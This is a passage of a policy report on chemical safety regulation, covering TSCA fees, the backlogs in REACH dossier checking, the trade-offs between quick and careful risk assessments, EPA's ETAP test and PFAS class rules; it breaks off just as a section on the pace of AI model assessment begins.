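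Congress took up these changes partly because EPA's authority to charge TSCA fees was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Fees pay for about a quarter of the new chemicals programme, according to Senator Whitehouse, the committee's senior Democrat. The Senate draft would have extended the authority by 20 years (Bloomberg Law, *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program*, 2026). With elections approaching, Congress put off the amendments and extended the authority only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026).

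Democrats won control of both houses in November, according to *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala, 2026). The Republicans who drafted the two bills will therefore lose control of the committees in January. Whitehouse said in March that he would support renewing the fees alone if the parties could not agree on anything more.

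## Does it help to make companies supply the data first?

In the European Union (EU), companies have to do more testing under REACH, a 2006 regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. A company must send safety data to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before it sells a chemical in quantity, whether the chemical is old or new. This rule is titled "no data, no market" in the regulation.

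Europe began with much the same problem as the United States. Its inventory listed about 100,000 substances on the market before September 1981. Makers had to test newer chemicals but generally did not have to test these older ones.

### How registration works

Any company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year in the EU must register it. Polymers such as PVC are exempt, but the chemicals used to make them are not. Companies that sell the same substance normally register together. One submits the shared data and the others pay part of the cost, which also avoids repeating animal tests.

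The file of data, called a dossier, grows with the amount that a company makes or imports. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it:

| Tonnes a year | Examples of data added | Main deadline for existing chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Physical properties, bacterial mutation test, skin allergy test | May 2018 |
| 10–100 | 28-day animal study, the company's own safety assessment | May 2018 |
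| 100–1,000 | 90-day animal study, study of harm to fetuses | May 2013 |
| 1,000 or more | Study of fertility and offspring | November 2010 |

The bacterial test is the Ames test, which EPA never made compulsory. At the lowest level, an existing chemical with no warning signs needs only the physical data. Companies can also leave out a test at any level if they justify the omission, for instance with results from a similar chemical.

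The amount of data a company must supply rises with tonnage, partly because testing costs are easier to recover on larger sales. If a set of tests cost €100,000, a company selling 1,000 tonnes a year could recover the money in one year by adding 10 cents to the price of a kilogram. A company selling 10 tonnes would have to add €10. But tonnage is only a rough guide to danger, so known carcinogens had to meet the 2010 deadline even at one tonne.

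The 1976 Act let existing chemicals stay on sale without new data, but REACH allowed this only until a deadline that depended on the chemical's tonnage. According to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?*, companies had submitted nearly 90,000 registrations when the last deadline passed in 2018. These covered more than 20,000 substances, so most of the old inventory was never registered. Some of the missing chemicals were exempt or sold in tiny amounts, and companies had stopped making others. No one learned whether the discontinued chemicals were safe, but a company would have to supply data before selling one in quantity again.

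Britain copied REACH when it left the EU, but let companies carry over their registrations and send the data later. Most dossiers submitted there by the end of 2025 still contained little data, according to *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* by HSE, the British regulator.

### The queue for checking

ECHA first checks that a dossier is complete. Software does most of the checking, and staff reviewed 31 per cent of submissions manually in 2025. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 13,978 new and updated dossiers that year, 13,600 acceptances and 151 refusals. A complete dossier can still contain a poor study or a weak justification for leaving one out, but the company can sell the chemical once ECHA has accepted the dossier. Much as with existing chemicals in the United States, the product then stays on sale by default while it awaits closer review.

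That closer look is a compliance check, in which ECHA's scientists examine whether the data meet the legal requirements. If something is missing, they send the company a draft decision and then a binding one. The company may need to run new tests, and ECHA must later check the results. In 2025 ECHA completed 190 full checks, issued 208 final decisions and closed 180 older cases. It had planned 200 of each and blamed the shortfalls on changes in its teams' capacity and on computer problems.

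ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* reports that ECHA had checked 16,100 dossiers, or 23.5 per cent of the total, by the end of 2025. That left about 52,000. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026) reports that ECHA checked more than 10,000 in the five years to 2025. At that average of about 2,000 a year, checking the rest would take 26 years, and at the 2025 pace of nearly 1,200 it would take 44. But ECHA would never finish at either pace, because companies also submit about 3,800 first-time registrations a year.

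ECHA doesn't have to check every dossier. The law originally required it to check only 5 per cent at each tonnage level, and the European Commission raised this to 20 per cent in 2020. ECHA concentrates on chemicals above 100 tonnes a year, and by 2025 it had checked 34.5 per cent of them. In 2025, companies registered only 40 substances at that level for the first time, while ECHA checked 196 substances in all, so the queue of high-volume chemicals is probably shrinking.

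It is less clear how many different substances ECHA has checked since it began. The total was 2,380 in the 2025 statistics but 3,200 a year earlier, according to National Law Review's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025). A cumulative total can't fall, so ECHA has presumably changed how it counts.

### How good are the data?

When ECHA checks the data companies submit, it usually finds something missing. According to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017), ECHA made 183 new checks and 168 requests for more information in 2016, a failure rate of about nine in ten. ECHA's 2018 evaluation report found important information missing in about 75 per cent of cases, according to Schober's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data*.

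These figures probably make the dossiers as a whole look worse than they are, because ECHA chooses to check many that it has reason to worry about. In 2025, for example, it examined 13 dossiers from companies that had left a joint registration to file on their own, and nearly all failed.

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment took a broader view in three studies for the German Environment Agency. The first, *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015), screened dossiers that companies had submitted by the 2010 deadline for chemicals of at least 1,000 tonnes a year. It checked for data on harms such as mutations, reproductive damage and toxicity to wildlife. Many companies had given reasons for omitting a test or had used results from a related chemical. A quick screen couldn't settle these "complex cases", so the institute left them for a second phase, as the German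 chemical industry's association, VCI (2015), explained in its response.

*REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017) then examined those arguments, again for the largest-volume chemicals. The study covered 1,814 dossiers, according to the German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2018). Press coverage led with the finding that 32 per cent of the chemicals did not comply with EU rules, which the Food Packaging Forum, a Swiss foundation, cites in its summary.

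The third study, *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020), covered chemicals in a lower tonnage band, 100 to 1,000 tonnes. It examined eight kinds of health and environmental data, along with estimates of how much of each chemical reaches the environment. On average, 45 per cent of the entries for each kind of data complied, 24 per cent did not, and 31 per cent were too complex to judge, according to the Food Packaging Forum. In a subset of 500 dossiers, 46 per cent failed on toxicity to wildlife but only 9 per cent on reproductive toxicity, according to CIRS Group, a consultancy.

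The German figure of 24 per cent seems to conflict with ECHA's 75 or 91 per cent, but they measure different things. The German figure is the average failure rate for one kind of data, whereas a dossier fails ECHA's check if any required item is missing. If each of eight items had a 24 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, the share of dossiers with at least one failure would be:

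1 − 0.76⁸ = 0.89, or 89 per cent

A careless company probably makes several mistakes in the same dossier, so failures are not independent and the real share of dossiers with at least one fault would be lower. It would still be at least 46 per cent in the subset of 500, because that many failed on wildlife toxicity alone. A dossier with one fault may also contain much sound information. Few of the high-volume American chemicals had even a basic set of public data in 1998.

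Some importers never register their substances at all. Inspectors in 29 European countries carried out 2,603 import checks and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, according to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026). The inspectors targeted these checks, so the share among all imports may be lower.

### The queue for regulatory action

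Once the data show that a chemical is harmful, the EU can respond in several ways. It can give the chemical an official hazard classification, which determines its warning labels and can trigger limits under other laws. It can add a "substance of very high concern" to a list of chemicals that companies may use only with permission (authorisation). Or it can restrict the chemical directly, with anything from limits on one product to a near-total ban. The Commission decides on restrictions with the member states, after ECHA's committees have assessed the risks, costs and benefits.

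These committees have become a second bottleneck. In 2025 ECHA began processing 95 proposals for hazard classification, but its risk committee adopted only 41 opinions. The committees delivered no opinions on restrictions that year, as ECHA had expected, because they were still working on two very large proposals. One covers chromium(VI) compounds, which companies use in metal plating, and the other covers the whole PFAS family. ECHA says the committees' workloads are increasingly unsustainable. Member states nominate the committees' members, so ECHA can't simply hire more.

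No official average exists for the time from a finding of harm to a restriction, but for formaldehyde it was 12 years. The EU settled the question of hazard in 2014, when it classified formaldehyde as a presumed human carcinogen. In 2023 the Commission adopted limits on how much of it furniture and many other products may give off, and these took effect in August 2026. PFAS may take longer than most chemicals because the proposal covers thousands of substances. Five countries submitted it in January 2023, and the committees, which normally have about a year, had not finished by the end of 2025.

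Authorisation had a backlog for a different reason. A ruling by the EU's highest court led many chromium(VI) users to apply separately, and companies sent in about 230 applications between 2021 and 2025, nearly 90 per cent of them for chromium(VI). The committees then caught up, giving opinions on 40 uses in 2025 while companies applied for only 14 new ones. The Commission has meanwhile asked ECHA to draft an EU-wide restriction on chromium(VI), which would need one decision instead of the hundreds needed for authorisation.

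The EU has still restricted chemicals faster than the United States. In July 2026, the Commission counted 11 restrictions adopted since 2022, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). EPA issued only five final rules on existing chemicals in the ten years after the 2016 reform. Company data doesn't fully explain this difference, because EPA must also defend its rules under TSCA's strict "substantial evidence" test. The campaign group HEJSupport also complains in *Progress in Chemicals Management Must Be Matched by Faster Action* that many planned European restrictions are late and that people remain exposed in the meantime.

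REACH therefore greatly increased the supply of data, but a company can file a dossier much faster than ECHA can check it or the EU can act on it. Hundreds of companies can run tests at once, while nearly all of their results go to one agency and the most serious cases go to two committees.

### Was it worth the cost?

The best argument for REACH is that it lets officials decide which chemicals to examine. EPA's 2014 list of 90 priority chemicals could include only those that someone had already studied. ECHA has screened every high-tonnage chemical in its database and sorted them into those that need more data, those that need regulation and those that need nothing further for now (ECHA, 2022). In 2025 it screened 119 substances that had newly passed 100 tonnes a year and found that 18 might need an official classification or a restriction. The screening is only as reliable as the dossiers,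 and a bad study could put a harmful chemical in the wrong group. But a rough screen of nearly everything should miss less than a careful review of only the chemicals that are already well known.

The data have also led to official findings. The Food Packaging Forum reports that in the five years to 2021, ECHA used company data to help add 71 chemicals to the EU's list of official classifications because they might cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm. In the next five years, the EU added or revised 202 entries, 63 of them for chemicals in the most serious categories for these harms.

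Supporters of REACH say it also pushes companies to withdraw or replace harmful chemicals before anyone bans them. Some companies surely did, since any that would not pay for data had to stop selling the chemical in quantity. The fall in authorisation applications also fits this claim, but companies may be waiting for the chromium(VI) restriction. Measuring the effect would require knowing which chemicals companies dropped for safety reasons and what they used afterwards.

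The data requirement hasn't stopped companies from introducing new chemicals either. Companies in Europe registered an average of 361 new substances a year between 2021 and 2025, while EPA counted 124 production starts for new chemicals in 2024. The European number may include some older substances that had only just passed the one-tonne threshold, so the gap could be smaller than it looks.

The obvious weakness is that companies choose the studies and write the safety assessment themselves, much as an AI developer does when it writes a safety case (its argument that a model is safe enough to use). Companies have a reason to interpret doubtful results in their own favour. ECHA can ask for an audit of the laboratory work behind a study, but it requested only 12 in 2025, 11 of them random. Companies are also slow to update old dossiers, according to ECHA's five-year review, as summarised in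 SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026). A company that has already registered gains nothing by sending better data early, unlike one waiting for EPA to approve a new chemical.

Animal testing is a harder problem. REACH treats new tests on vertebrates as a last resort, and companies need ECHA's permission for the longer studies required above 100 tonnes. ECHA usually grants it. CHEManager's *ECHA publishes REACh Evaluation Report 2014* reports that of 129 decisions on proposed tests in 2014, ECHA accepted 112 as they stood, changed 16 and rejected one. Companies can avoid many tests by arguing from existing data, but the German institute found those arguments hard to judge. Sparing animals therefore slows checking, unless regulators can agree on simpler rules for accepting such arguments.

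Registration costs small firms more for each kilogram they sell, and few of them employ toxicologists. They can pay lower fees, so ECHA has to check that they are small. It completed 408 of these checks in 2025, about a year after the companies had registered. From February 2027, it will check a company's size before granting the discount. But the fee is often small compared with the price of a share of the test data.

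### The revision that stopped

The Commission announced a revision of REACH in October 2020. It was meant to improve the quality of dossiers, simplify authorisation and restriction, and tighten control of imports, so it would have dealt with most of the bottlenecks. After several postponements, the Commission's quality-control board rejected a first version in September 2025.

On 27 April 2026 Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, announced that the Commission would not propose the revision after all. She said reopening REACH would be wrong when companies needed legal certainty, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). Chemical industry groups welcomed the decision and civil society groups opposed it. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) cites a campaign group's count of 93 meetings between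 the Commission and industry and 14 with civil society.

The decision holds for the Commission's current term, which runs until 2029. Meanwhile, the Commission plans to change the technical annexes of REACH, which it can do through committees of national officials, without a new law. It could still require more data on low-tonnage chemicals this way. It no longer appears to be considering registering polymers or redesigning authorisation. In June the Council of the European Union asked environment ministers what else they could achieve without a new law, including how to stop unregistered imports.

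In November 2026 ministers approved simpler rules on chemical labels, cosmetics and fertilisers, but these do not change REACH's registration system. They also postpone revised labelling requirements from 2028 to 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026). A separate proposal from July 2025 would strengthen ECHA's finances and committees. Parliament's environment committee adopted its amendments to that proposal in April 2026, according to the European Parliament's *European Chemicals Agency and amending regulations* (2026).

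## When is a quicker, less certain assessment the better one?

An office that spends less time on each chemical can assess more of them, but it will probably make more mistakes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and what happens to the public while it waits for a more careful assessment.

### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that moral judgments are part of a scientist's job. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People would want very strong evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the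 chance of making the wrong decision "inductive risk".

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), explained why this is hard in toxicology. Scientists have to weigh the two kinds of error long before they have a probability to report, for instance when they set a threshold for statistical significance or classify an unclear result. In one of her examples, from a study of dioxin in rats, three sets of pathologists examined the same liver slides between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Pathologists who count doubtful growths as cancer raise more false alarms but miss fewer real cancers. EPA made a similar choice for DINP when it started from the lower of two doses that differed tenfold.

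Once an assessor has a probability *p* that a chemical is harmful, restricting it is the better choice if:

*p* × cost of a false negative > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false positive

If passing a harmful chemical is nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the assessor should restrict any chemical with more than a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. The "more likely than not" standard in the 2026 House draft would be right only if the two mistakes were equally bad.

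### Delay as a source of error

The inequality leaves out the time it takes to estimate *p*. Cranor (1997), in *The Normative Nature of Risk Assessment*, included it when he applied the argument to carcinogens. He is a philosopher who sat on a scientific advisory panel for California, and he proposed that regulators should minimise a total:

(false negatives × cost of each) + (false positives × cost of each) + cost of the procedure

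A harmful chemical sold without an assessment does the same harm as one an assessor passed by mistake. An office that insists on near-certainty may therefore make very few errors in the assessments it finishes and still leave the public exposed to hundreds of harmful chemicals.

Cranor thinks scientific training makes this worse. Researchers learn to avoid false positives above all, because a wrong result can mislead everyone who builds on it. But in a study of limited size, stricter standards against false positives produce more false negatives. Even a careful animal study can miss a lot. If a chemical gives cancer to one animal in 100, the chance that a group of 50 has no cases at all is:

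0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605, or about 60 per cent

Laboratories partly get around this by using very high doses, but then they have to guess what happens at low ones.

Slow assessment can also do harm when products have to wait for approval. Cranor gives the example of life-saving AIDS drugs. He adds that some parties to these debates want slow, thorough science for products already on sale but quick decisions on new ones, and he attributes this to self-interest.

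### California's quick estimates

California voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. According to the *Final Statement of Reasons* from OEHHA, the state office that administers it, the law bars businesses from knowingly releasing listed carcinogens into sources of drinking water. Businesses must also warn people before exposing them to a listed chemical, unless the exposure is too small to matter, which for a carcinogen means a lifetime cancer risk of no more than 1 in 100,000. To calculate the dose that carries this risk, the state needs an estimate of the carcinogen's potency.

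A conventional cancer potency estimate took six months to five years of one person's work. *Improving the Regulation of Carcinogens by Expediting Cancer Potency Estimation* (Hoover, Zeise and colleagues, 1995) describes a faster method. It selects results from a large published table of animal cancer studies, using the criteria that agencies already used, and applies standard formulas without a long review of each chemical. The quick estimates agreed well with the conventional ones that agencies had already produced.

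Cranor reports that California used such methods to estimate the potency of 200 substances in less than a year. He estimated that assessing 200 substances would cost $7 million to $70 million by conventional methods, about $4,000 by one quick procedure and $40,000 by another. In *The Social Benefits of Expedited Risk Assessments* (1995), Cranor modelled the total cost to society of both approaches. The quick approach had a lower total cost across a wide range of values for the two kinds of mistake, even when he assumed that animal data were extremely unreliable.

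Cranor was also a co-author of Hoover and colleagues' paper, so he was not a neutral judge of the method. The shortcut also depended on existing animal studies, each of which had taken years and perhaps $2 million, so California saved time only on the analysis. The shortcut would have helped with many of the chemicals waiting for IRIS, but not with the thousands that no one had tested.

Errors in quick estimates also do less harm under Proposition 65, because a needless warning label costs a company much less than a needless ban. Cranor's *Information Generation and Use Under Proposition 65* attributes the law's success partly to its shifting the burden of proof to companies. A company that thinks an estimate is too strict can produce better evidence and has a reason to do so quickly.

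### Cheap tests and rodent studies

The choice for untested chemicals is between a quick laboratory test and a long animal study. In *Cost-effectiveness of short-term tests for carcinogenicity*, Omenn and Lave (1986) concluded that tests on cells and bacteria were accurate enough to screen the many chemicals that no one had properly tested for whether they cause cancer.

A year later the evidence for quick tests looked weaker. Tennant and colleagues' *Prediction of chemical carcinogenicity in rodents from in vitro genetic toxicity assays* (1987) compared four common cell and bacterial tests, including the Ames test, with two-year rodent studies of 73 chemicals. Each quick test agreed with the rodent result for only about 60 per cent of the chemicals. Combining the tests didn't help, because they tended to be wrong about the same chemicals.

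But the rodent study is also an imperfect standard. In 1988 Lave and several colleagues calculated that for most chemicals it was not worth its price. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Rat Studies' Value Doubted*, they noted that 30 per cent of the chemicals in one testing programme behaved differently in rats and mice. If results in rats correctly predict results in mice only 70 per cent of the time, they are probably no better at predicting results in people, who are less like rats. *Moving Forward in Human Cancer Risk Assessment* adds that many rodent tumours arise in ways unique to rodents, so the long study also raises many false alarms. When a quick test disagrees with the rodent study, the rodent study may therefore be the one that is wrong.

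The choice also depends on how many chemicals are harmful. Cranor reports from his own modelling that short-term tests are the better way to initially identify carcinogens if at least 7.5 per cent of chemicals cause cancer. Below that share, false alarms begin to outweigh the cancers prevented.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 untested chemicals are on sale and 10 of them are harmful. Each harmful chemical does one unit of harm a year until the government restricts it. An office has 20 years and a choice of two tests.

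The careful test makes no mistakes, but the office can test only 5 chemicals a year, so it needs all 20 years to finish. A harmful chemical waits 10 years on average to be tested. At one unit of harm a year each, the ten harmful chemicals together do about 100 units of harm.

The quick test misses 2 of the 10 harmful chemicals and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 harmless ones. The office can run 50 of these tests a year, so it finishes in two years. The 8 harmful chemicals it catches wait an average of one year for testing and do 8 units of harm in total. The 2 it misses stay on sale for all 20 years and do 40 units. The total is 48 units, less than half the harm done under the perfect test.

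The price is that 9 harmless chemicals stay under restriction for 19 years each on average, or 171 years in all. The quick test avoids 52 units of harm, so it is better if each year of needless restriction costs less than:

52 ÷ 171 = 0.3 units

The quicker, less certain assessment would be better only if restricting a harmless chemical were less than about a third as bad as selling a harmful one. That is plausible for a solvent with good substitutes, but perhaps not for a chemical that hospitals depend on.

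The office can do better by using both tests. The quick one flags 17 chemicals, and giving the careful test to those alone takes 3.4 years. If the careful tests start after the quick ones finish, the results are:

| Approach | Units of harm | Years of needless restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Careful test only | 100 | 0 |
| Quick test only | 48 | 171 |
| Quick test, then careful test of the 17, restricted meanwhile | 48 | 24 |
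| Quick test, then careful test of the 17, on sale meanwhile | 70 | 0 |

In the last row, the office uses the quick test only to decide which chemicals to test carefully first. It never restricts a harmless chemical, and the public still suffers 30 per cent less harm than with the careful test alone.

Most of the remaining harm comes from the two chemicals that the quick test missed. The office could spend the rest of the 20 years giving the careful test to the 83 chemicals that passed. Doing so while restricting flagged chemicals would reduce the harm from 48 units to about 35.

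These results depend on the invented numbers. If only 2 of the 100 chemicals were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the quick test on its own would be worthwhile only if needless restriction caused a loss of less than 0.06 units a year. With 30 harmful chemicals, the limit would be 1.2 units.

Whether chemicals can be sold while they wait for testing matters just as much. If no chemical could go on sale until it passed, the careful test would prevent all harm from the chemicals, but it would keep the 90 harmless ones off the market for a combined 900 years. The quick test would cut that to 261 years but let through two harmful chemicals, which would do 38 units of harm. It would be the better choice only if each year of keeping a harmless chemical off the market did more than 0.06 units of harm.

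### Putting a price on delay

Economists use a more general method for such calculations, called value-of-information analysis, to estimate how much a test result would improve a decision on average. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked at EPA, extended the method in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* to include the losses from waiting for the result.

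They compared two imaginary tests of a chemical to which 350 million people are exposed. Before testing, the harmful dose could lie anywhere in a ten-million-fold range. Their official can reduce exposure at a cost of up to $2.2 billion a year, and the reduction takes effect two years after the decision. The official values each life at $8.8 million and tries to minimise the combined cost of illness and regulation over 20 years. In the first scenario the results were:

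| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a result | 1 year | 5 years |
| Price | $5,000 | $5 million |
| Range of uncertainty left | 10,000-fold | 100-fold |
| Value of the result if it came at once | $9.8 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Cost of the delay | $2.9 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Value after the delay | $7.0 billion | −$2.3 billion |

Test B is more informative but does more harm than good, because people fall ill while the official waits for its results. In this scenario, even a perfect test would have negative value if it took five years.

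That result depends heavily on the assumption that the official waits for the test result before acting. With no test at all, the best decision was to cut exposure by 73 per cent immediately. In reality, the official could impose temporary limits and adjust them when Test B was finished, which would avoid much of the harm from the delay. The quick test, Test A, also led to a lot of over-regulation. The official restricted about 48 per cent of chemicals with Test A, compared with 22 per cent with perfect knowledge.

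Hagiwara and colleagues also modelled an official who ignores the cost of regulation and acts only when fairly sure that the risk is above a fixed limit. For this official, the slower test was sometimes worth more. When scientists already knew the harmful dose to within a 100,000-fold range, the quicker Test A was worth $168 million and the slower Test B was worth $1.4 billion. Test A added so little information that the official still couldn't decide in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent with Test B.

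Even then, Test A gave a better return on each dollar, since it cost a thousandth as much. That matters to an office with a long queue and a fixed budget, but much less when the decision concerns a single important chemical and $5 million is trivial compared with the harm.

### EPA's five-day test

EPA applied this method to a real test, the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP), which it adopted in March 2024. Laboratory staff dose rats for five days and then measure gene activity in 12 tissues. They find the highest dose that causes no coordinated change in gene activity, convert it to an equivalent human dose and divide that by a safety factor. EPA uses ETAP only for chemicals with no suitable animal or human studies.

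Harrill (2024), in *The Scientific Underpinnings of the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP)*, gives the example of a little-studied PFAS called MOPA. The most sensitive tissue was the uterus, and the human equivalent dose was 0.0279 milligrams per kilogram a day. EPA divided this by 300:

0.0279 ÷ 300 = about 0.00009 milligrams per kilogram a day

The margin that EPA wanted for DINP was only 30, so the larger factor is partly a price for knowing less.

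The case study compared ETAP, which costs about $200,000 and takes less than a year, with a two-year rodent study and a traditional assessment, which together cost about $4 million and take eight years. EPA took realistic ranges of exposure from a model covering 1,578 chemicals and ranges of toxicity from data on 1,522. It then created 360 scenarios, half for each of the two kinds of official, by varying the number of people exposed, the costs of illness and control, and other inputs.

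For the official who weighs costs against benefits, ETAP was the best choice in 82 per cent of scenarios and the traditional assessment in none. In the other 18 per cent it was best not to test at all. At the highest exposures, for example, waiting even for the quick test cost more than the result was worth. For the official with a fixed risk limit, ETAP had the larger net benefit in 89 per cent of scenarios and the better return on each dollar in 99 per cent.

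In a middle scenario for the first official, the delay cost $11 billion with ETAP and $169 billion with the traditional assessment. Harrill's example shows how such sums get so large. If a chemical causes illness that costs 100,000 people $10,000 each per year, the harm is $1 billion a year. Acting after two years instead of five reduces the total from $5 billion to $2 billion.

EPA was judging its own product, but it had outside experts review the draft. The EPA Board of Scientific Counselors' *Responses to Charge Questions* (2024) praised the analysis and agreed that ETAP was usually better under EPA's assumptions. The reviewers noted that the study assumed no prior knowledge of the chemical, and that the results might differ for one that scientists knew something about. They warned against using the study as a reason to abandon traditional assessments elsewhere. They also questioned the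 assumption that a decision to act cuts exposure by 90 per cent, because the reductions from EPA's real decisions vary widely.

The benefits also depend on EPA acting soon after it has a result. EPA took almost four years to turn its first methylene chloride evaluation into a final rule, and a court then struck the rule down. A faster toxicity test can't shorten that part of the process. EPA also didn't plan to use ETAP on a large scale. Its research office aimed to publish three to five of these assessments a year, and at five a year, assessing 1,000 untested chemicals would take 200 years. EPA abolished that office in February 2026.

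### How well do the rapid methods work?

ETAP does well on the comparison EPA designed it for. Harrill reports that for chemicals with both kinds of study, the doses from five-day tests and long studies correlated at 0.91. They typically differed by a factor of nearly four, about what one would expect from the normal variation between repeated studies. For 20 chemicals that already had an official EPA safe dose, the quick value typically differed by a factor of 2.3. In one case it was almost nine times higher, which would have allowed much more exposure.

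Cell tests are faster still. In 2007 EPA began ToxCast, which uses robots to expose cells and proteins to small amounts of many chemicals and record hundreds of biological responses. Tox21, which EPA runs with the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health, has screened about 10,000 substances in a similar way.

Cell tests have been poor at predicting which disease a chemical will cause. In *A Comprehensive Statistical Analysis of Predicting In Vivo Hazard*, Thomas and colleagues (2012) tried many statistical methods on early ToxCast data, but the results predicted harm in animals only weakly, about as well as chemical structure alone did. Cell tests are better at finding a dose that is probably too low to do harm. In 2020, Paul Friedman and colleagues compared cell and animal results for 448 chemicals. For 89 per cent of them, the dose that affected cells was lower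 than the dose that affected animals. It was typically about 100 times lower, so a legal limit based on it would often be far too strict. But if people's actual exposure is lower still, an office can reasonably put that chemical at the back of the queue.

Assessors can also avoid testing by inferring a chemical's effects from those of similar chemicals. EPA has done this with new chemicals since the 1970s, and European companies do it in their REACH dossiers. This method costs almost nothing, but small changes in structure can greatly change a chemical's effects. Ethanol and methanol differ by only one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, yet many people would go blind or die if they drank as much methanol as the amount of ethanol that makes someone drunk.

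MOPA is an example of how far off such a guess can be. EPA's safe dose for PFPrA, a similar compound, is about five times higher than the ETAP value for MOPA, and EPA's safe dose for GenX is about 30 times lower. An assessor would have allowed too much MOPA by reasoning from PFPrA and been much too strict by reasoning from GenX. Using several similar chemicals reduces the danger, if they have been tested.

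### PFAS as a class

Regulators can go further and treat a whole family of chemicals as one. The case for this is strongest for PFAS. Harrill refers to an international list of 4,729 PFAS, and EPA has averaged about 2.2 risk evaluations a year since 2016. At that rate, evaluating each one would take more than 2,000 years. Companies could also keep replacing a restricted PFAS with a close relative that no one had studied, as happened when GenX was introduced as a safer alternative.

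Kwiatkowski and colleagues argued in *Scientific Basis for Managing PFAS as a Chemical Class* (2020) that PFAS have enough in common to be managed as one class. Nearly all of them either last for a very long time in the environment or break down into other PFAS that do. If one turns out to be harmful, it can't easily be removed, so the harm from a false negative may be permanent. The usual approach of selling first and correcting mistakes later works badly for them.

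The main argument against treating PFAS as a class is that they differ in toxicity. EPA's safe doses for PFPrA and GenX differ by more than 160-fold, and some PFAS are large, solid polymers that the body hardly absorbs. A single dose limit for all of them would be much too strict for some or too loose for others. PFAS are more alike in persistence than in toxicity, so persistence is a better basis for a common rule.

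A regulator can limit the unfairness by also grouping chemicals by use. Banning every PFAS in ski wax would do little damage even if most of them are harmless, but banning them all in medical implants could kill patients. The regulator can also let a company show that its own chemical doesn't belong in the group. Congress took a class approach in the 1976 Act, which named PCBs, a family of 209 compounds, and did not require EPA to prove that each one was dangerous.

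### What quick tests miss

A five-day study of adult rats can't directly observe a cancer that takes two years to grow or a defect in a developing fetus. ETAP instead looks for any coordinated change in gene activity, on the theory that a dose too low to cause one is too low to do lasting damage. The good match with long studies supports the theory, but only for the kinds of harm those studies looked for. EPA says an ETAP value is meant to protect against effects other than cancer. It covers cancer only when the disease depends on an earlier biological change that doesn't happen below a certain dose. In 2024 Harrill still listed harm to the developing brain, the immune system and reproduction among the effects to be assessed with separate methods.

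The drug industry has already had trouble with a quicker cancer test. *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* describes how companies began using genetically engineered mice, which develop tumours sooner than ordinary ones. One common type produced many false negatives. An industry scientist said the available mice represented at most three of the ways cancer can start. A regulator at the Food and Drug Administration said a drug could pass in two or three kinds of mouse and still cause cancer. Testing it in 20 kinds might solve this problem, but would take longer and cost more than the standard two-year study.

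Blind spots of this kind are more dangerous than random errors. If a test misses 20 per cent of harmful chemicals at random, repeating it will catch most of those it missed, but repetition doesn't help if the test misses every chemical that works in a certain way. Companies that screen their products with the test will also drop the ones that fail, so the harmful chemicals that reach the market will increasingly be those the test can't detect. An office that relies on a quick test should therefore give the slow one to a random sample of the chemicals that pass, because it otherwise has no way to learn how many harmful ones it is missing.

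### What the courts accept

Quick methods have also failed in court. In 1989 OSHA issued a single rule, which Cranor cites as an example of faster regulation, that set limits for 428 air contaminants. OSHA mostly adopted numbers that a professional association of industrial hygienists had already published. The Eleventh Circuit threw out all the limits in 1992 because OSHA had not shown for each substance that workers faced a significant risk and that employers could feasibly meet the limit. Most of OSHA's limits still date from around 1970.

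The judges applied a law that required OSHA to make its case for each substance, and TSCA has similar requirements for EPA. In *East Fork*, the Fifth Circuit rejected a broad assumption about protective equipment that would have let EPA avoid studying each workplace. A ban on an existing chemical based only on a five-day rat study would probably fail too.

EPA can rely on quicker, less certain assessments where the law requires less evidence. It can restrict a new chemical that only "may present" an unreasonable risk. It can also use quick tests to choose which existing chemicals to evaluate first, since that choice restricts no one. Cranor recommends matching the strength of the evidence to its use. Weak evidence may be enough to warn people about a chemical or to order more tests, but a legal limit on exposure needs stronger evidence. Congress or a state legislature can also lower the standard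 for particular decisions, as California's voters did for warnings.

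## Are AI models released faster than they can be assessed?

Leading AI developers release new models every few weeks, and some outside testers get only days with a model before it goes on sale. Whether testers are falling behind depends on the test, because some tests finish within hours and others take longer than the model stays in use.

### How often new models arrive

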